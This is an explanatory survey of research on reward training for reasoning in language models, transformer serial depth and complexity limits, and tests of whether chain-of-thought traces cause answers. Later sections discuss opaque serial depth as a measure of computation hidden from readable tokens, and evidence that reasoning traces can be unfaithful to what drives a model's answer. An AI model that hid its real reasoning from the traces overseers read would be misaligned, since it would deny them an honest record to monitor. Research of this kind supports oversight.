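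*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that rewards can build new abilities by improving simpler ones. As an invented example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 70 percent of the time, so it solves the whole problem in about 3 percent of attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, the model solves the whole problem about 60 percent of the time. The model could already do each step, but doing them more reliably lets it solve a problem it almost never solved before.

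The gain from outcome-reward training depends heavily on the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9 percent on five benchmarks with the prompt format used for R1-Zero, and 33.1 percent with no format. After outcome-reward training on suitable questions, it reached about 40 percent whichever format they used. So about 25 of the 32 points gained under the R1-Zero format came only from recovering an ability that the format had suppressed. Llama-3.2-3B, which is weaker at mathematics, gained little from the rewards until the researchers gave it more pretraining on mathematical text.

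The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that the limits depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. ProRL, one of the projects it covers, reported that long training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks, but that the gains levelled off on others.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) proposed that base models can already reason and that training mainly teaches them *when* to use that ability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several related explanations by changing a base model's output. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. At each step of their main experiment, both models received the same preceding text. If their most probable next tokens differed, a program used the trained model's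 token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

| How the base model wrote | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.0% |
| "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own most probable token wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models differed | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| (The trained model alone) | 19.3% |

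Borrowing about 4 percent of the tokens from another model recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. The combined responses were also longer, averaging 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. The base model could evidently continue a long solution if the other model made certain choices for it, but it seldom made those choices itself.

Four percent is about 250 tokens per response, so the trained model has many chances to redirect the reasoning. Most of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording, and opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only 2.1 percent. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that accuracy can rise even when the word "wait" almost never appears. The fixed rule inserted "Wait" when the base model wrote a section heading right after a formula, whether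 or not anything needed checking, and accuracy fell by more than half.

These results support Venhoff and colleagues' view that timing matters, but they don't separate timing from content, since the trained model determined both where the interventions occurred and what they said. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which would take only the reflective words from the trained model, insert them where that model would place them, and compare this with a rule that inserts them equally often.

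The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base. The lead over the base could be due to chance, but the lead over the trained model was statistically supported. So the trained model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own score at 256 attempts.

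A model can also acquire much of this improvement without any rewards of its own, by imitating a reward-trained model. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-32B base on traces from its reward-trained version, using the next-token loss, and it almost matched that version's accuracy on single attempts. Traces from later stages of the reward training produced better models than traces from earlier stages. The rewards were still needed to find the traces.

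## Can next-token prediction itself be made to reward thinking?

Outcome-reward training needs questions with known answers, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. But ordinary text can also be used to check a model's predictions, because the true next token is always available. Since 2024, several research groups have let a model write a thought before it predicts what comes next, and rewarded the thought if it improved the prediction.

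### Summing over thoughts

Suppose a text has just asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and the next token is "77". If the model writes a thought z before it predicts this token x, the probability of the token is

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z),

summed over every thought the model might write. Say it lists the primes half the time and then gives "77" a probability of .9, and otherwise writes something useless and gives it .1 (invented numbers). The sum is .5. The model can raise it by predicting better after each thought or by writing the useful thought more often.

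Ordinary next-token training computes the probability of a text in one forward pass, without sampling any thoughts, so it gives the network no information about which thoughts would have helped. As Zelikman, Harik and colleagues point out in *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a model that already predicted text perfectly would gain nothing from thoughts. Thoughts can help only because real networks predict text imperfectly.

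Nobody can add up all possible thoughts, so researchers sample a few and usually try to raise the average of log p(x | z). In the example this average is −1.20, while the logarithm of the true sum is −0.69. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, prove that the average can never exceed the true value, and that the two are equal only when the choice of thought makes no difference to the prediction. The gradient of the average has two parts:

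E[log p(x | z) ∇ log p(z)] + E[∇ log p(x | z)]

The first part makes a thought more probable the better the model predicts the text that follows it. The second part is ordinary next-token training with the thought as extra context. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same two parts to train models on questions with reference answers.

In the earlier invented example, the slope of the next-token loss was q − 0.1, where q is the share of solutions that include working. This slope didn't depend on how much the working helped. Suppose the model instead does the same working in a thought, which takes up no place in the text. If the correct answer again has a probability of .95 with the working and .30 without it, its average log-probability is q log .95 + (1 − q) log .30, and the slope becomes 1.15q(1 − q), where 1.15 is log(.95/.30). Training now always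 raises q, and raises it faster the more the working helps, though the target is still the next token of text that someone else wrote.

### Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

Zelikman and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B on web pages about mathematics. The model writes a short thought after every token of a passage. A modified attention pattern lets it write all these thoughts in parallel, each based only on the text before it. Because the thoughts make predictions worse early in training, a small added network sets how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the ordinary prediction. Training reinforces a thought if it made the next few true tokens more probable than the other thoughts at the same position did.

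Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.9 percent before the further training to 10.9 percent after it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it rose from 36.3 to 47.2 percent. The model wasn't trained on either benchmark and answered without showing any working. Training on general web pages instead gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent. Longer thoughts helped more, although accuracy in several runs eventually fell again. The paper also plots accuracy against the number of times the network ran, but the gains above aren't adjusted for the extra computation.

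The average token became hardly any easier to predict. Predictions improved mostly on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a passage on making magnesium nitride, for instance, starting to write out the reaction in a thought helped the model predict that the next step was to heat the metal.

Quiet-STaR rewards useful thoughts but can't reward longer ones, because every thought has the same length. The added network can keep a thought from affecting the prediction, but only after the model has written it.

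### Reinforcement Pre-Training: rewarding a correct guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let each thought run to thousands of tokens. In their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next and then makes a guess. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

For a single token, the average RPT reward is the sum over thoughts, p(x), without the logarithm. If 60 percent of writers continue with "examples" and 40 percent with "steps", the average log-probability is highest when the model gives them probabilities of .6 and .4, but the average RPT reward is highest when the model always guesses "examples". So RPT keeps the target token but no longer encourages calibrated predictions.

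The starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already wrote long reasoning traces. The training text was 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, from which the researchers removed the tokens that a smaller model found easy to predict. They then tested the model on tokens from 200 other problems, at three levels of difficulty:

| Percentage of tokens predicted correctly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
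|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, thinking first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, thinking first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The starting model did far worse when it thought first, so much of the improvement in the last row came from learning an unfamiliar task. The gain over ordinary prediction is 3 to 4 points, and each guess can use up to 8,192 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent.

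Dong and colleagues found that RPT raised the starting model's accuracy on a set of reasoning problems from 51.2 to 56.3 percent, while ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered it to 10.7 percent. Length calibration may explain the drop, since published solutions contain no long reasoning traces. The researchers didn't compare RPT with another method given the same amount of computation.

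### RLP: rewarding the gain in probability

RLP, developed mainly at NVIDIA, pays for any improvement in the prediction, even if the true token is still not the most probable one. The reward for a thought z is

r = log p(x | z) − log p̄(x),

where p̄(x) is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the true token from .2 to .5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to .1, the reward is −0.69. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss.

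In each document, a program picks one token at random and the model writes 16 thoughts before predicting it. Training makes thoughts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, without using the ordinary next-token loss.

The no-thought baseline does not affect these updates, because it is the same for all 16 thoughts and cancels when the algorithm subtracts their average reward. The published procedure therefore rewards a thought for being better than the other thoughts, so if all 16 make the prediction worse than no thought would, the least harmful still becomes more probable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that moving toward less harmful thoughts still raises the average reward. But the prompt tells the model to think every time, so the training never compares thinking with not thinking.

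RLP is also the method with the clearest comparison on equal computation. The researchers trained the base model Qwen3-1.7B in several ways and averaged its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction, same text as RLP | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Next-token prediction, about the same computation as RLP | 6 billion | 38.0% |
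| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

The second row is a weak comparison because ordinary training updated the weights only about 28 times (170 million tokens in batches of 6 million), while RLP updated them 200 times. In the third row, ordinary training made about 1,000 updates, and RLP still scored 5 points higher. The training text for this table was a collection of reasoning questions and answers. RLP reached 42.1 percent when trained on web pages, but these were also question-and-answer pages, so they aren't a random sample of the internet.

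RLP also raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model from 42.8 to 61.3 percent. The comparison model received additional ordinary pretraining instead. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and outcome-reward training, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Later training would evidently have supplied most of RLP's gain anyway.

The reward produced better models when training allowed longer thoughts, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens. In another set of runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a limit of 64 tokens during training lowered the average to 11.5 percent, from the untrained model's 34.0. The average was 38.9 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2 percent with 2,048, and doubling the limit again added nothing. The models trained with tight limits may have learned to stop before finishing a solution, so these results don't measure the value of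 long thoughts alone.

### Predicting sentences and hiding the text

A single next token is often trivial or arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model think and then predict a whole sentence. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the true continuation. In a variant, the model fills in a missing sentence from the text on both sides. RLPT rewards the right meaning instead of the exact words, so it departs further from the next-token loss than RLP does.

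Base models couldn't follow the task's instructions, so Li and colleagues first fine-tuned them to follow instructions. For Qwen3-4B, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 7.3 to 20.6 percent, and RLPT then raised it to 27.2. Using outcome rewards instead of RLPT gave 27.6 percent, and using them after RLPT gave 29.9. Predicting sentences worked almost as well as training on problems with known answers, but for mathematics the researchers had added selected questions and answers to the text, so the two kinds of training may have had much in common. RLPT also improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on most general benchmarks. The researchers compared each model with its fine-tuned starting point, not with a model that received the same amount of computation in ordinary training.

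In all these methods the model predicts from the text and the thought together, so it may ignore the thought. In BOW, which Shen and colleagues proposed in response to their complaint about shortcuts, one model reads the text and writes its reasoning, and a second, frozen model predicts the next word from that reasoning alone. The reward is the probability that the second model gives to the true next word. For "I like fruits a lot, so for lunch, I ate two", the first model might reason that the next word is a fairly large fruit, and the second would then spread its probability over apples, pears and bananas. BOW also penalizes predictions that differ from the one the second model would make from the text itself, which discourages reasoning that just names one or two words.

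The separation isn't complete, because the reasoning can quote the text, as it does in the paper's example. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 45,000 words that another model had selected from 178 mystery stories as needing reasoning. BOW beat two other kinds of training on all ten benchmarks, but one of these, ordinary next-word training, badly damaged the models, cutting Llama's score on MMLU-Pro from 50.5 to 12.8 percent. Compared with the original models, BOW improved Qwen on seven benchmarks and Llama on five, mostly by small amounts. The main results don't adjust for computation.

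### The cost of a thought

With RLP's settings of 16 thoughts of 2,048 tokens each, thinking at every position in a 1,000-token document would require generating about 33 million tokens. The researchers therefore rewarded only one token per document, or about 100,000 of the 170 million tokens in the 200-step run. Each step still took 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of this effort would be wasted on ordinary text. After "the person is run-", the next token is almost certainly "ing", and Zelikman and colleagues conjecture that extra thought has little or no effect on predicting most online text. Choosing in advance which tokens to think about saves computation, but then the model doesn't learn where thinking is worthwhile.

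*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) aims to keep the benefit of thoughts without the extra computation of generating them when the model is in use. It trains the model in stages, ending with reinforcement learning that returns it to ordinary prediction without written thoughts.

RPT's success may also depend on its starting model, which already reasoned at length, because a reward can only select among thoughts that the model writes. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried RPT on the base model Qwen3-1.7B, which averages about 35 percent on their benchmarks. The model reached 41.7 percent when RPT could reward many tokens per document, but only 35.7 percent in a run on different text that rewarded as few tokens as RLP. RLP reached 43.4 percent in the first comparison and 42.9 percent in the second. So RPT can help a base model, at least according to a competing team. But Qwen3's pretraining text may have contained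 reasoning traces, so even this base model may already have written useful thoughts for the reward to select.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first adds a teacher model's thoughts to ordinary pretraining text and trains a model to predict both the thoughts and the text with the next-token loss. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to think before it predicts the next stretch of text.

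### Procedure or target?

RLP changes only one of the four premises behind the original argument. The model now writes part of its own context, and training scores what follows. This change is enough to reinforce useful thoughts, so the incentive was missing largely because of the training procedure. RPT, RLPT and BOW are weaker evidence of this because they also change how training scores a prediction.

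A new training procedure doesn't by itself teach a model to think longer only where needed. RLP's reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so the model has no incentive to think less on easy tokens. The same is true of a looped network trained on the plain loss.

The reward also depends on matching what the author wrote, even if it is wrong. Suppose a student's solution to the problem about primes ends in 80 instead of 77. A thought containing the correct sum makes 80, the actual next token, less probable, so training discourages it. A thought that leads the model to predict the student's error gets a higher reward. Sutton's objection that such a model mimics people therefore still applies, but mimicking them can give a model a reason to think.

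## What can a model compute by writing tokens that it cannot compute in one pass?

The transformer's design gives one reason to think that a model's answer often depends on its long reasoning trace, whatever training led the model to write it. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through a written token. Without written tokens, some computations may take more steps than the network can perform in one pass.

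### Up through the layers and back to the bottom

During a forward pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Attention at layer 31 reads the vectors that layer 30 produced at the current and earlier positions, and can't read anything from layer 32. Suppose a network has 60 layers and a user gives it 1,000 tokens. The network applies a layer 60,000 times (60 layers at 1,000 positions), but it handles the positions in parallel, so the longest chain in which each application needs the result of the one before is only 60. A longer prompt adds more applications but doesn't lengthen this chain.

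When the model writes the 1,000 tokens itself, the chain can be much longer, because each new token goes back in at layer 1. The second pass can then start from a result that took 60 layers to compute and add another 60 steps. After 1,000 tokens, the chain can reach about 60,000 steps.

A model can pass information from a higher layer to a lower one only through the tokens it writes. Later positions can read earlier vectors through attention, but a vector from layer 30 is available only from layer 31 upward. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. A token carries no information back if the model would have written it whatever the earlier layers had computed.

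"Layer" is a loose unit, since one layer involves many operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the network down into operations on at most two numbers. Adding up 4,096 numbers then takes 12 steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of such operations that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same function. Lengthening the text from about 1,000 tokens to 131,000 adds only 140 steps for the largest model, or little more than 1 percent.

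Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, use a similar measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each vector and S the length of the text. With 60 layers, 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 5,160. Doubling the size of the vectors adds less than 5 percent, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of openly released models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead obtained longer chains of computation by having models write more.

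The argument fails for designs that provide another way back. In latent reasoning, for example, the network's last vector becomes its next input directly, without first being reduced to a token. Recurrent layers pass information sideways, from one position to the next within the same layer, so a chain can go along the text as well as up the stack. Counting in layers, and using the same 60 layers and 1,000 positions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis gives:

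| Design | Longest chain that avoids written tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Recurrent layers | about 1,060 |
| Latent reasoning | about 60,000 |

Looped models fall in between, depending on the number of loops. OpenAI doesn't publish the designs of its models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote its chief scientist as saying that the depth of the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he measures depth in a similar way, these models also need written tokens for much longer chains.

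### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a question lists pairs of positions whose objects swap. The task is to give the final order.

| Swap places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |
| 1 and 4 | A E B C D |
| 2 and 3 | A B E C D |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so a model that writes out the orders just has to make one easy update at a time. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so recording one takes 7 bits, which fit in a few tokens or even one.

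A network that has to answer immediately can't make 1,000 such updates one after another in 60 layers, but it could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until a single rearrangement is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps, so a 60-layer network could, in principle, do the task in one pass if each round took no more than six layers. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so any fixed number of layers eventually becomes too few for this method. Mathematicians know a method for four objects whose depth doesn't grow with the number of swaps, but they know of none for five and widely believe that none exists.

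In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each step could rearrange all five objects. The models learned the task well when they could use written intermediate orders. Without those, their accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

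Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the comparison might have reflected this extra supervision rather than greater depth. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained other models to output the correct intermediate order at each position of the input. These models got the same supervision, but their outputs never became inputs to a later pass, and they still failed. This kind of supervision was enough for inputs of moderate length when the task was adding numbers modulo 7, which a shallow network can do in parallel. Extra supervision therefore doesn't explain the benefit of written steps on the harder task. But the failures don't prove that the networks lacked the capacity, since training may have failed to find a shortcut such as combining swaps in pairs.

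For some tasks, no comparable shortcut is known. One example is squaring a number repeatedly, taking the remainder after division by a fixed number each time. Starting with 3 and dividing by 101 gives 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some versions of this calculation must be done one squaring at a time. Li and colleagues used a prime divisor, which doesn't exactly meet those assumptions, but the task was still hard for their models to learn without written steps. With written steps, one layer was enough.

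### What mathematicians have proved

Theorems about transformers usually fix the network's depth and describe what it can compute as the input gets longer. They compare the network with a circuit, in which simple gates compute with zeros and ones. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT, or whether more than half of its inputs are 1.

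A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with majority gates, provided each number in the network uses bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that attention takes averages, which majority gates can compute in a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of circuit layers can therefore simulate one transformer layer, so a circuit of fixed depth can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

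The class P is believed to be much larger. It contains every problem that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in n. A transformer's position between TC0 and P depends on how many tokens it writes before the answer:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
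| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can decide by reading the input once |
| Up to any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The swap task belongs in the third row, since a machine with 120 states can keep track of the order.

Li and colleagues give a simple reason why a very short trace adds so little. If each written step is a single yes or no, ten steps allow 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can examine all of them at once and keep the one that the model would have written, without waiting for any step to finish. With 1,000 steps, there are about 10^301 possible traces, which is too many to examine.

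Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the result about P in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far to find that position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. The tokens serve as the machine's memory, and *t* tokens are enough to imitate *t* steps.

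Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which each token records the output of one gate in a circuit. They describe writing the output as resetting its depth to zero, because it becomes part of the next input. A circuit with T gates then takes T tokens, whatever its depth. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer of constant size can solve some basic mathematical tasks by writing out a derivation in common mathematical notation, so the written steps don't have to be in a special code.

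All these results depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions it selects and never includes the current one. It also needs a slightly generalised version of the normalisation step found in real transformers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, which lets their transformers solve some problems outside P.

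Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, so the limit on answering in one pass is a conjecture for networks whose precision grows with log n. Almost no one expects the two classes to be equal, but if they were, written steps would add nothing in this theoretical sense. The limit is a theorem for networks in which every number has a fixed number of bits. Such a network can't tell in one pass whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, but it can with enough written steps.

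These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular 60-layer model will fail. The proofs also use hand-chosen weights, which training may not find. A model can need written steps even for a problem within TC0, as with the product of 50 signs, where the difficulty was in learning. A polynomial number of tokens can also be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million, far more than the thousands of tokens in a typical long trace. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical.

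### What blank tokens can add

Suppose a user adds 1,000 dots to a question instead of letting a 60-layer model write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model performs 60,000 more layer computations, but the longest chain of dependent steps is still 60 layers, because no result is fed back into the first layer. The same is true if the model writes the dots itself, provided it would have written them regardless of what it computed.

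The extra positions can still help with work that splits into many independent parts. For example, to find out whether any four people in a group of 30 all know one another, a network could use one blank position for each of the 27,405 possible sets of four. It could check every set at the same time and then use attention to collect the results. The squaring task has only one calculation to do at a time, so the extra positions don't help with it unless a parallel method exists.

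*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) reaches the same class for transformers that compute with numbers of about log n bits, and notes that the tokens add parallel width but no serial steps. Blank tokens can therefore let a network use all the computation its fixed depth allows, but if TC0 is smaller than P, they can't replace written steps.

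This doesn't depend much on the details of the design. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, prove similar results for ordinary softmax attention and for an idealised kind. What the network can compute depends mainly on its depth and the precision of its numbers. Once it has enough blank positions, larger vectors, or precision beyond about log n bits, don't let it compute anything more.

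### Facts that never appear together

Written steps can also help with questions that need very little depth. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski et al., 2023) attributes this to how facts are distributed in the training data. Many texts mention that Paris is the capital of France, and others describe the climate of Paris, but few describe the climate of "the capital of France". A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then continue from a name that often appeared near descriptions of the city's climate in training.

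The underlying calculation is short. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) P(C | B),

summing over the possible values of B. Suppose B is true 90 percent of the time when A is, and C is true 90 percent of the time when B is and 10 percent of the time when it isn't (invented numbers). C is then true in 82 percent of cases with A. If the training texts mention A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the model has had no direct practice at predicting C from A. It may simply fall back on how common C is overall, say 50 percent. But if it first writes down whether B is true, it has had plenty of practice at both steps, and C will come out true in about 82 percent of its samples.

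Prystawski and colleagues show that intermediate steps help when the training data consist of overlapping clusters of strongly linked facts. When two facts often appear together, a model can learn the connection directly and has less need for an intermediate step.

A 60-layer network has more than enough depth to look up a capital and then its climate. Writing the capital first helps because training gave the network little practice at combining the two facts in one pass. Unlike the argument about depth, this explanation predicts that writing "Paris" should help, writing another city's name should hurt, and writing a row of dots should do little, since the dots contain no fact that the training data link to the answer.

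### Being an input and making a difference

Reasoning tokens always have an effect in one sense, because with fixed weights, the question and the text so far determine every vector the network uses to predict the next token. After 1,000 tokens, a program could delete all the vectors and recompute them from the text alone, up to small rounding differences. Replacing "so" with "thus" anywhere in the trace will generally change some of these vectors. This is true of every transformer and every trace, even one that contributes nothing to the answer, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning matters.

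A model's answer may not depend on what its reasoning tokens mean. For example, a model might know from memory that the primes below 20 add up to 77, but still list them before answering. If someone removed 13 from the list, the model's vectors would change, but it could still answer 77. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that later computation may ignore a reasoning trace even though the trace is part of its input, and that results about a network's capacity don't establish what a trained model has learned.

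If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than a model's layers can provide in one pass, and the model solves it reliably, then some intermediate results must have passed through the tokens. But it is hard to show that a real problem needs such a chain, because there may be a shortcut or the model may have memorised the answer. The tokens could also carry the intermediate results in a form that a reader wouldn't recognise.

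A model can rely on a reasoning trace that doesn't fully record its computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares reasoning tokens to the state of a computer program, which is the information the program needs to continue. In the swap task, "C E B D A" is enough to continue from, but it doesn't show which swaps were made, because many lists of swaps lead to that order. Most of the computation in each pass may also never appear in the tokens, since they only have to contain what later passes need.

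Boman proposes testing a trace by comparing the model's answers after its own trace, a correct trace from elsewhere, a trace with one small error, an irrelevant trace of the same length, and no trace. In the swap task, the small error can make this test precise. Suppose a researcher changes the order after the third swap from "C E B D A" to "C E B A D" and lets the model finish. The model will end with "D B E C A" if it continues from the altered line, or "A B E C D" if it works from the original list of swaps. With only six swaps, a large network might have enough depth to do either.

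## Does changing the reasoning change the answer?

Researchers have run tests like the one Boman proposes since at least 2023, editing a model's trace while keeping the question the same. The results are harder to interpret than the test suggests, because models often detect the edits and respond to them.

### Two routes to the answer

A question can affect the answer by two routes:

> question → trace → answer
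>
> question → answer

Along the upper route, the model writes reasoning based on the question, and the reasoning affects the answer. Along the lower route, the model uses the question directly when it writes the answer. An ordinary transformer always has both routes available, because it can attend to both the question tokens and the reasoning tokens.

A model's answer can agree with its trace even if the trace didn't cause the answer. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, points out that some process inside the network might produce both. A researcher can rule out this shared cause by giving the model a trace that it didn't write for that question.

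Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". Let q be the plain question, q′ the question with the hint, and t and t′ the traces that the model writes for each. P(q, t) is the probability that the model answers B after question q and trace t, averaged over the traces it might write. The hint then has three kinds of effect:

- total effect: P(q′, t′) − P(q, t)
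- direct effect: P(q′, t) − P(q, t)
- trace-mediated effect: P(q, t′) − P(q, t)

With invented numbers:

| Question shown | Trace written for | Chance of answering B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain question | 20% |
| With hint | Question with hint | 60% |
| With hint | Plain question | 30% |
| Plain | Question with hint | 45% |

The total effect is 40 percentage points, the direct effect 10 and the trace-mediated effect 25. The last two don't add up to 40 because here the hint and the trace reinforce each other.

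These are effects of the hint. The causal effect of the trace itself is P(q, t\*) − P(q, t), where t\* is an edited trace and the question stays the same. This effect can be large even if the hint affects the answer only directly, not through the trace.

### What each edit measures

| Edit | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Deletion: remove part or all of the trace | Whether the model reaches the same answer without that text |
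| Corruption: plant an error | Whether the answer follows the altered content |
| Paraphrase: change the wording and keep the meaning | Whether the answer depends on the wording |
| Insertion: add a sentence | Whether new content in the trace can steer the answer |
| Resampling: have the model write a sentence again and continue | How much depends on this sentence compared with others the model might have written |

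The result also depends on whether the model continues reasoning after the edit. If it has to answer immediately, the edit can only affect the answer directly. If it continues, the edit can also affect the answer by changing later sentences, but the model can correct the edit.

All these tests require a model to continue from a reasoning trace it didn't write. Anyone can set this up with an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. In 2023 Tan could also do it through the public interfaces of GPT-3.5 and two other closed models, because their reasoning was part of the ordinary reply. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excluded closed models because the public can't access their thinking tokens. Changing the vectors inside a network also requires access to its weights. The evidence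 on reasoning models in this section therefore comes from open-weight ones and may not hold for the most capable closed models.

### Early tests on short traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its reasoning traces averaged four sentences. Another model rewrote one sentence of a trace to include a mistake, and the assistant then wrote the rest of the trace and answered.

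In one question, 30 percent of a population owned a television and 24 percent of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2 percent. When the planted sentence changed 24 percent to 20 percent, the assistant calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers that changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
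| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

The last column is roughly an average over the places where the mistake could occur. It somewhat overstates the effect of the mistakes, because the assistant resampled the rest of the trace and would sometimes have changed its answer even without the mistake.

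The assistant relied on its trace most in algebra, where it did badly without one, and hardly at all on easy science questions. But a trace can affect many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one point, yet mistakes in them changed almost a third of the answers.

Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the assistant didn't seem to be storing useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

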